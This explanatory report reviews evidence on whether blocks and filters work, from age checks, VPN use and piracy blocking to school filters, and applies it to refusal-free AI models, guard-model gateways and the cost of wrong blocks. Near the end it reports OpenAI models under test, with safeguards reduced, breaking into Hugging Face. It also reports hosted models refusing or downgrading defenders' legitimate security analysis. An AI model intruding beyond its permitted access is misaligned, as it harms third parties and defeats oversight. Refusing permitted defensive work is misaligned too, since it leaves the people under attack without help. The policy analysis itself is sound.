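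The count doesn't separate children from adults or show why people use VPNs, so it doesn't mean a million people are evading age checks. Among the children in BMG Research's survey who had used a VPN, 30% said they did so to keep their activity private, the most common reason, and 22% said they wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games.

### Where the hours went in the United States

American researchers have come closest to measuring everything people do when a website blocks them. Twenty-five states have passed laws since 2023 that require pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors from nearly all of those states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

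Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 internet users. Software on the users' own devices collected the records, and it kept working when somebody turned on a VPN. For each state where Pornhub closed, the researchers compared the time people spent on adult sites, from 16 weeks before the closure to eight weeks after, with the same weeks in states where Pornhub was still open. A nationwide change in habits would affect both groups of states, so it would cancel out.

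They then worked out what happened to every 100 hours that people had been spending on the 25 most popular adult sites:

| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

These numbers fit the formula for the share of harmful use that filters stop. Coverage was 50%, because only half of the hours were on sites that obeyed the law. Users found another route for 40 of those 50 hours, so the circumvention rate, measured in hours, was 80%. If the restrictions blocked everything else, the share stopped is 50% × 20%, or 10%.

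If all the other sites had closed too, and their users had turned to VPNs at the same rate, about 60 of the 100 hours would have continued. The real number would probably have been higher, because some of the people who had moved to an open site would have got a VPN instead.

If the circumvention rate is 80% when measured in hours, the share of people who get round the block could be much lower, because heavy users account for most of the hours. Among devices that visited adult sites, the busiest third averaged about 37 minutes a week and the least busy third about eight seconds. If everyone in the least busy third had stopped visiting, total time on the sites would have fallen by less than 1%.

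Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on restricted sites, though people may have spent a little of that time reading Pornhub's notice that it had closed. The software also couldn't record private browsing windows, and everyone in the panel was an adult, although the laws were meant for children. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But use fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without. The evidence on teenagers is therefore mixed, but total time on adult sites fell by 15% or less in every group.

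Lang and co-authors studied the same laws through Google searches. They compared each state that passed a law with a mix of other states, weighted to match its earlier searches. According to CSMaP's *Age verification and public adaptation*, a summary from a research centre at New York University, searches for a major site that ignored the laws rose by 48.1% over three months and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. Search data are a good sign of which way people moved, and here they agree with the browsing records, but they don't show how many people moved. They also miss people who have already turned on a VPN, because Google then places them somewhere else.

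People can undo a restriction almost completely by switching to other sites. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues found that Pornhub's owner lost 37–51% of its visits after it deleted every video from unverified uploaders, about 80% of its collection. Other sites gained visitors slowly, but within six months they had probably absorbed all the lost visits. Many of those visits went to barely regulated sites, some of which spread malware.

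### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia has required large social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts since 10 December 2025. Early results suggest widespread evasion. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) surveyed teenagers four months later and found that about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds was complying. *Social media* (2026), the Max Planck Society's account of the updated study, reports compliance of 27% in March and April and 6% in June. Three-quarters of the teenagers said the ban was easy or very easy to bypass.

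Most children who kept their accounts may not have had to do much. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked children aged 10 to 15 why they still had accounts (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). About half (50.2%) said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Some had acted to get round the ban, most often by listing their age as 16 or over (37.1%), but few had used a VPN. eSafety suggests that children had little need for such workarounds while it was so easy to keep an account. The low rate of VPN use is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if platforms checked ages properly.

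Australia's social media ban reduced the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with at least one account from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months. Use fell less, from 86% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. The law restricts accounts, but a child without one can still watch videos on some platforms or borrow a sibling's login. Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds* describes a smaller survey in *The BMJ*, of 408 adolescents in New South Wales. Three months into the ban, more than 85% of the under-16s surveyed were still using platforms that the law covers.

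Some of the early effect also wore off, with compliance falling from 27% to 6% between the two surveys. A change in who answered can't explain the whole fall, because compliance also fell sharply among the teenagers measured in both surveys, though there were only 93 of them. Half of the teenagers in the June survey said they had left at least one banned platform and then returned when they realised that most others had stayed. On average, teenagers said they would quit if about two-thirds of their peers did.

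The strength of this peer pressure limits the comparison with AI. A teenager who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends, while a pupil who can't reach a refusal-free chatbot at school loses very little socially. A school's block on such chatbots might therefore hold better than Australia's ban has. But a downloaded model, unlike a social media account, stays just as useful if everyone else stops using it.

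### Free access in Beijing and blocked piracy sites in Britain

People may not get round a block even when they can do so for free. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool that gets past China's national firewall. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on the foreign news sites that the government blocks, so the information the students took in hardly changed.

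This goes further than the argument about friction, which holds that small inconveniences put people off, because the researchers had removed the inconvenience and the students still lacked interest. But when Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, those students kept reading it after the encouragement ended. A block that works because few people care about what is behind it could fail soon after something makes them curious, such as a popular video about what an uncensored chatbot will write.

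Whether blocking reduces exposure also depends on how many alternatives remain. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher et al., 2020) compared three rounds of blocking by British internet providers. In 2012 the providers blocked a single dominant site, The Pirate Bay. Its users moved to other piracy sites or turned to VPNs, and they didn't use legal services any more than before. After the providers blocked 19 sites in 2013, and again after they blocked 53 in 2014, people who had used the blocked sites pirated less and spent more time on paid, legal services.

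Blocking many sites at once made users search harder for one that still worked. Legal services also offered many of the same films for a modest price, which gave people an acceptable alternative. An internet provider that blocked one website offering refusal-free models would probably get the same result as in 2012. Blocking dozens might do more, at least among people whose questions an ordinary chatbot would answer, but somebody who wants working ransomware has no legal substitute.

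### Filters at home and at school

In 2018 Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash, of the Oxford Internet Institute, examined whether teenagers whose parents used filters saw less sexual material online. They found that filters accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in what teenagers reported. Techdirt's *Research Confirms The Anecdotal Evidence* presents this result as proof that filters are a waste of money. In their analysis of European survey data, Przybylski and Nash found that between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one child from seeing such material. In a second study, of British teenagers, they found no significant protection.

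The 0.5% figure is weaker support for Techdirt's conclusion than it looks. If half of all homes had a filter, and 12.5% of teenagers in those homes had seen sexual material compared with 17.5% in the others, having a filter would explain only about 0.5% of the variation between teenagers. Yet if the filters caused the difference, they would have cut exposure by more than a quarter and spared one child for every 20 homes that used them. At the other end of Przybylski and Nash's range, where 77 households would have to use a filter to spare one child, the difference would be only 1.3 percentage points.

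Surveys like these also can't establish what effect the filters had. Some parents may install a filter after finding something on a child's phone, which would make filters look less useful than they are. Parents who use filters may also supervise more closely, which would make filters look more useful. The British result is the stronger reason to doubt that filters help, because Przybylski and Nash published their plan for that analysis in advance, and a large benefit would probably have shown up.

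A home filter doesn't apply when a teenager uses a friend's phone. A school has more control over its own network, but Turner (2021), in *An investigation into the efficacy of URL content filtering systems*, found that this may not be enough. He read a Western Australian high school's logs for about four months of 2010 and five months of 2011. By his count, 95% of the students who used the internet in the first period got past the filter, and 86% in the second.

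The filter blocked every request for a listed site that reached it in the normal way. The successful requests all went through another server, which the school's settings had left open, and the staff never noticed.

Many of the students probably hadn't noticed either. In 2010 about 96% of all their requests took this route, including ordinary requests for sites the school allowed. Turner thinks some computers may have been sending everything that way automatically. The 95% is therefore the share of students who reached blocked sites, and can't be used as a rate of deliberate evasion. The logs also contain hundreds of thousands of requests for websites designed to get people past filters, so some students were clearly trying. Loading one page can generate many requests, though.

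The harm was also smaller than the percentages suggest, because much of the blocked traffic was for Facebook, YouTube and advertising that loads inside other pages. Still, a test of that filter on a list of forbidden sites would have given it a perfect score while nearly every student was getting past it. This was one school's mistake from 15 years ago, so it can't show how well school filters work in general. But a school that puts a guard model on its gateway could make the same mistake, and would need to check whether traffic can get around the model as well as how well the model works.

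### Blocks on AI services

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot because it was dissatisfied with the company's explanation of how it handled personal data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, and Italians could still download them or use them through other companies.

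Whether running a local copy counts as evasion depends on what the block is for. The Italian authority wanted to protect personal data, and a copy running in Milan sends none to DeepSeek, so local copies hardly made the block a failure. The same block would have achieved much less if Italy had wanted to stop people from getting certain answers, because a local copy can still give them.

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, after xAI promised stronger safeguards. There are no reliable figures on how many people got round either block.

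Those blocks may have been more useful as pressure on the company than as barriers. The company runs Grok and can change it for every user at once, so a government that wants it to stop producing such images can bargain with the company. Nobody can change the copies of an image model that people already have on their own computers.

### A website and a file

Blocks have worked best when people had only a casual interest. Many British children seem to have left within seconds of reaching an age check, and many Beijing students did not use a free way past the firewall. Blocks have been least effective among people with an established habit, especially when a similar site was still open.

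A single circumvention rate for all AI users would therefore be misleading. A pupil who idly wonders what an uncensored chatbot would say about ransomware has little motive to get round a block, and an ordinary chatbot will answer many of the same questions. A fraudster who expects to make money has much more reason to try, and few legal alternatives. The British surveys suggest that perhaps 5% of teenagers deliberately defeat a strong check in a year, though more avoid it by going elsewhere. Among American adults, about 80% of the hours spent on restricted pornography sites continued by another route. Such pupils are probably closer to the 5% figure and such fraudsters closer to 80% or above it, but neither figure comes from people using AI.

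Refusal-free models may also be harder to block than the websites in these studies, because a VPN has to work on every visit, while a pupil needs to download Dolphin only once. Over time this can make a large difference. Suppose that in any month 2% of the pupils who don't yet have a copy get one, and that nobody deletes it. Then

share with a copy after n months = 1 − 0.98^n

About 22% of pupils would have a copy after one year and 38% after two. A monthly survey would find only about 2% getting past the block, so the school might think it was working well. The real figures could be lower, because pupils lose interest and replace their laptops, or higher, because they share copies. Half of the British children who had got round an age check had learned how from friends, and a friend can pass on a model along with the advice.

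Pirated films, like models, are files, and blocking many piracy sites still reduced piracy. But viewers have to return to the sites when they want new films, whereas a downloaded model can answer new questions for years without an update. It will gradually fall behind newer models, which matters to someone looking for flaws in the latest browser but much less to someone writing fraudulent emails.

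Blocking a repository is also unlikely to keep a popular file out of reach for long. Chinese users, for example, turned to mirrors of Hugging Face. The largest models are a partial exception. Few people can run GLM-5.3 at home, so most who want an altered version need a host, which they must connect to each time they use the model. Blocking these hosts could therefore work about as well as blocking websites, though people could still use VPNs or hosts that haven't been blocked yet.

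## What wrong blocks and traffic inspection cost

An internet provider that blocks a site hosting refusal-free models may also block unrelated sites, such as a charity or a software library, because they can share an address. A guard model may block requests for help from a company that is under attack. To find the few harmful prompts on a network, a gateway has to read every prompt, including the harmless ones.

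### The case against broad filters

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Brennan Center and Britain's Open Rights Group have long opposed broad web filters. They care less about the average error rate than about which subjects are wrongly blocked. Heins and colleagues describe how early filters searched for words such as "breast" and so blocked a lot of material on health, women's rights, and gay and lesbian issues. Websense classified a Holocaust remembrance page as "racism/hate". A filter with a low average error rate can therefore still block many of the pages on one subject.

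The groups also object to private companies deciding what to block. The American law on school and library filters covers only images that are obscene, show child abuse or are harmful to minors. Courts judge obscenity partly by local standards, so no software can apply the legal definition. Libraries had to buy products that blocked text too, in categories the companies had chosen. Heins and colleagues argue that this censored far more than a direct government ban could have. They add that the companies' politics influenced what the filters blocked, including criticism of filtering software.

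Website owners rarely learn of a block, because nobody has to tell them. In 2015 an official British working group reported that no website owner had used its channel for reporting wrong blocks. Killock, Cowburn and colleagues suspect in *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* (2019) that most owners didn't know their sites were blocked.

Filters also tend to spread to new subjects. When David Cameron, then prime minister, announced Britain's home filters in 2013, he spoke about pornography and children. By 2019 British filters also covered alcohol, drugs, religion and politics.

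Supporters of filtering reply that better design can reduce all these harms. A household that chooses a filter has accepted some mistakes, appeals can correct them, and a short, careful list makes fewer of them. Some evidence supports the last point. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) compared security blocklists with records of which websites used the listed addresses. Almost half of the addresses hosted only one domain, so blocking them would affect no other domains. The rest hosted more than one, but the result shows that blocking by address need not do much damage if filter operators choose the addresses carefully.

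### What British filters blocked

Killock and colleagues tested how appeals work in practice. The Open Rights Group published their report with Top10VPN, a site that reviews VPNs. Their online tool had checked more than 35 million websites and found over 760,000, about 2%, blocked by at least one British filter. Since 2017, people had used the tool to send providers 1,881 requests to unblock a site, and more than 1,300 of these succeeded.

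The providers unblocked 98 sites offering counselling, support or mental health services, and more than 55 belonging to charities and other non-profits. At least 59 sites for victims of domestic violence or sexual abuse had been on a blocklist at some point, and 14 still were. Using keyword searches, the team also found more than 1,700 blocked sites about wedding services and 730 about photography, but hadn't confirmed that all of those blocks were wrong.

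The successful complaints amount to less than 0.2% of the blocked sites, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed and reported. People had asked for 122 counselling and mental health sites to be unblocked, and a simple search found 112 more that might still be wrongly blocked.

Providers took an average of eight days to respond to reports in 2018, though Virgin Media and Three took 11 and Vodafone took 21. A photographer might lose a few enquiries in that time, but someone looking for help after an assault may search only once. Of the 1,072 reports sent to providers that year, 294 went missing, and Killock and colleagues believe 153 of those should have led providers to remove a block. Providers often didn't reply even when they did remove one.

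Only the mobile networks offered an appeal, to the British Board of Film Classification, and few people used it. The board had made clear that networks shouldn't block VPN providers, yet the team found that the networks were still blocking around 300 VPN-related sites. Top10VPN has a commercial interest in that finding, but not in the one about counselling sites.

Customers could always switch the filters off, though mobile customers had to show identification to do so, and some customers didn't know the filters were on. A lodger or teenager who doesn't pay the bill may have no say. Killock and colleagues therefore wanted filters to be off unless a customer chose them, and preferred filters on a child's device to filters on the household's connection.

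Correcting wrong blocks would probably help less with an AI filter, because unblocking one prompt does little to keep the next from being wrongly blocked. To prevent that, the operator has to change the guard model's rules or make an exception for the user.

### One address, thousands of websites

The older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so websites often share an address. Companies such as Cloudflare also sit between visitors and websites to speed up delivery and absorb attacks. A visitor's browser connects to a Cloudflare address and sends the site's name, and Cloudflare returns the right page. In TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain*, Starzak of Cloudflare says some addresses may have "hundreds of thousands, or even millions of domains behind them".

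Spanish internet providers have blocked such addresses during football matches since February 2025, under a court order meant to stop pirate broadcasts. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by the censorship-monitoring non-profit OONI, measured the effect between January and June 2026. OONI used tests run by volunteers in Spain to find the blocked addresses, then looked up which of 9.2 million domains used them. The blocks affected 554,507 of those domains, or about 6%, at some point. Blocking between four and 20 addresses for an hour often affected more than 400,000 domains. One address belonging to the website builder Squarespace served 18,592 domains.

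The affected sites included the Australian Senate, several branches of Amnesty International, and the Australian register where people can bar themselves from online gambling. OONI inferred most of the affected sites from shared addresses and didn't try to open every one. Many of the sites probably have few Spanish visitors, and most providers lifted the blocks soon after each match. An ordinary Spanish user therefore lost less than the total suggests, though OONI also expects that it missed some blocked addresses.

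LaLiga, the football league, blames Cloudflare. In a statement reported by Xataka On's *Spanish soccer league ordered ISPs to block access to Cloudflare*, it accused the company of using legal businesses as a "digital shield" for criminals and said it hadn't asked for a broad block. Piracy costs the clubs money, but the league's estimates range from about €200 million to €600–700 million a year, and neither figure shows how much the blocks recover.

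The blocking has also grown. According to Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad*, a personal blog post, the court's ruling lists 123 addresses but lets the applicants add "successor" addresses at their discretion. LaLiga's president has reportedly put the current number at up to 3,000. In February 2026 the league and its broadcasting partner also obtained orders against two VPN companies.

Italy's system, Piracy Shield, gives even less opportunity to catch a mistake. Copyright owners submit addresses and domain names, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor the communications regulator, AGCOM, assesses the request first. In February 2024 the system blocked a Cloudflare address and made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October it blocked a Google domain that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both services stopped working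 in Italy for several hours.

AGCOM keeps the full blocklist secret, so Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, used a leaked copy that they checked against two lookup pages, one official and one commercial. They searched for websites that used a blocked address but that copyright owners had never reported by name. Of the 1,931 that responded, 617 offered streaming and 804 were impossible to classify. The remaining 510 had nothing to do with streaming, including the sites of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery.

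That is a tiny number beside the roughly 262 million domains in the team's main dataset, though they regard it as a minimum. The length of the blocks is more troubling, since affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. Italy has introduced a procedure for removing wrong blocks, and in 2025 AGCOM added a page where people can check a single address, but an owner has to suspect a block before checking. A Portuguese hosting company noticed a problem only when it lost email contact with Italian customers, and it asked for a new address without learning what was wrong with the old one. Companies also lease addresses to each other, and of the 453 blocked addresses that were leased to new users after the block, only two had come off the list.

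Many of the intended targets moved to other addresses. Of the 6,630 blocked domains for which Sommese and colleagues had address records, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list. Italy nevertheless extended the system to VPN and DNS providers in October 2024 and to films and television series in March 2025. France took more care, as its regulator verified each request and blocks lasted for a limited time. Sommese and colleagues think this explains why there were few complaints, but France has since passed a bill allowing immediate blocking.

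Russia's attempt to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018 went even worse. Telegram kept switching to new addresses at Amazon and Google. The regulator blocked more than 15 million addresses and disrupted shops, games and other services that used the same clouds, yet most people could still use Telegram. Russia lifted the ban two years later.

A provider trying to block an AI host would have the same difficulty. If a start-up put its refusal-free model behind Cloudflare, blocking the address might cut off thousands of other sites, and the start-up could change its address the same day. Blocking an Amazon address would usually affect fewer other sites, because Amazon tends to give customers their own addresses, but the start-up could rent another.

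Some of the damage would be hard to recognise, because programs also download from these addresses. A program may report only an obscure error when it is blocked, while someone who can't open a website may see a notice. In *Tell HN*, littlecranky67 describes spending more than an hour trying to find out why an automated software build kept failing. The build needed a file stored with Cloudflare, and access was blocked during a football match.

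Blocking a site by name spares other sites that share its IP address, but a precise block can still be a bad one. Spanish providers have blocked Women on Web this way since 2020, as Xynou explains in *Spain blocks access to reproductive rights website Women on Web*. Blocking a whole repository by name could even weaken other filters, because a provider that blocked Hugging Face to keep out Dolphin would also keep out Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, which a school might want for its own filter.

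### Defenders who look like attackers

A filter on a hosted AI service can make a similar mistake. In the best-known example, Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in because hosted models wouldn't analyse the attack. Some commentators have drawn stronger conclusions from this than the first-hand reports support.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that analyzing the attack required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code to hosted models, whose safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable. GLM-5.2 then helped the team reconstruct the sequence of events, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

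Hugging Face's own monitoring, which also uses language models, detected the intrusion, and the company says it then used GLM-5.2 to investigate. AsiaOne's headline, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), therefore overstates what the model did. The refusals delayed and inconvenienced the team during an emergency, but Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was or claim that the refusals made the damage worse.

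The intruders were OpenAI's own models under test, and they had not got past a public service's safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Still, the contrast that bothered Hugging Face was real, since the intruders worked without restrictions while the defenders had to look for another model. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but its co-founder Clement Delangue wrote on social media that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions".

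Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Coursera, cited the case as evidence for open models in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He soon ran into a smaller case himself, which he describes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked two coding tools to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source program he had helped create. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible attacks and then stopped. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

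Ng says that both tools refused, but the second offered weaker help, as Anthropic designed it to. His account is first-hand and fits what Anthropic says about its safeguards. But it covers only one team's experience, so it can't show how often this happens, and Ng is promoting both OpenWorker and open models. He adds that several security officers have told him of the same frustration. That isn't surprising, since some guard models flag most harmless prompts that look dangerous.

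Hosts can reduce the problem by checking who the customer is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing security or biomedical work to apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. OpenAI has a similar programme and admitted Hugging Face to it after the attack. This works like an allow-list, and it is safer than trusting what a prompt says about its sender, because attackers also claim to be defenders. But an organisation needs approval before the emergency, and a small clinic that discovers an intruder on a Sunday night probably won't have it.

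Hugging Face advises keeping an open model ready in advance. This works for a company that can afford the hardware, provided somebody has published a capable enough model. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, but they judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do. If every host had to filter security questions strictly, organisations without their own hardware would be worst off, because the attackers they face could still run a model privately.

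### The price of reading encrypted traffic

Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the attack logs and the credentials mentioned in them also stayed there. A gateway that inspects prompts reduces privacy by creating another place where private text is readable.

A browser behind a decrypting gateway cannot check for itself that a website is genuine, so the user has to trust the gateway to do that and to encrypt its connection to the site properly. If the gateway does either badly, the browser will still show the connection as secure.

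The gateway's private key is another risk, because anyone who steals it can impersonate any website to every computer that trusts the gateway. Starting in 2014, Lenovo sold laptops with Superfish, an advertising program that intercepted encrypted traffic in the same way. Every copy used the same key, which researchers extracted in 2015. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network could use that key to pose as a laptop owner's bank. A competent school or company would generate its own key, but it would still have to protect that key from theft.

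An internet provider can't easily inspect all its customers' encrypted traffic. OONI found that Digi, a Spanish provider, was intercepting connections to 7,334 addresses with a false certificate. Digi's customers hadn't told their computers to trust it, so browsers and other programs would normally reject the connection. Kazakhstan tried to get around this in 2019 by telling citizens to install a government certificate, but the makers of the main browsers blocked it.

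Even on computers that an organisation manages, some programs stop working when a gateway intercepts their traffic, because they accept only certificates chosen by their maker. Technicians can exempt these programs, but the filter then doesn't cover their traffic.

Inspecting prompts intrudes more on privacy than inspecting web addresses. A log of addresses might show that an employee visited a medical website, while a log of prompts could contain the employee's symptoms, a client's contract or a pupil's account of trouble at home. If the gateway sends prompts to another company's guard model, that company receives them too. An organisation can limit the exposure by deleting harmless prompts at once and restricting who can read the rest. But deleting prompts leaves less evidence for spotting someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

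Inspection also delays answers. At 50 tokens a second, a chatbot takes ten seconds to write a 500-token answer, but the user can normally start reading straight away. If a gateway holds the answer until a guard model has checked all of it, the user waits slightly more than ten seconds. Checking the answer as it appears avoids most of that wait, but the guard may then stop an answer late, as Anthropic found with its own output guard.

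Staff time may cost more than the computing. Suppose that 2,000 employees each send 20 harmless prompts a day and the guard model wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 200 a day. If each block takes five minutes to review, the reviews take almost 17 hours a day, which is work for about two full-time employees. A guard model that blocks one harmless prompt in 11 would produce more than 3,600 wrong blocks a day, and the company would probably stop reviewing them.

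A school can avoid much of this by choosing one chatbot whose host filters prompts on its own servers. The gateway then only has to allow that service and block the other AI services on its list, which it can do by domain name without decrypting traffic. The host can read the pupils' prompts, as it could anyway, but the school doesn't have to decrypt pupils' email and banking traffic to find those prompts.
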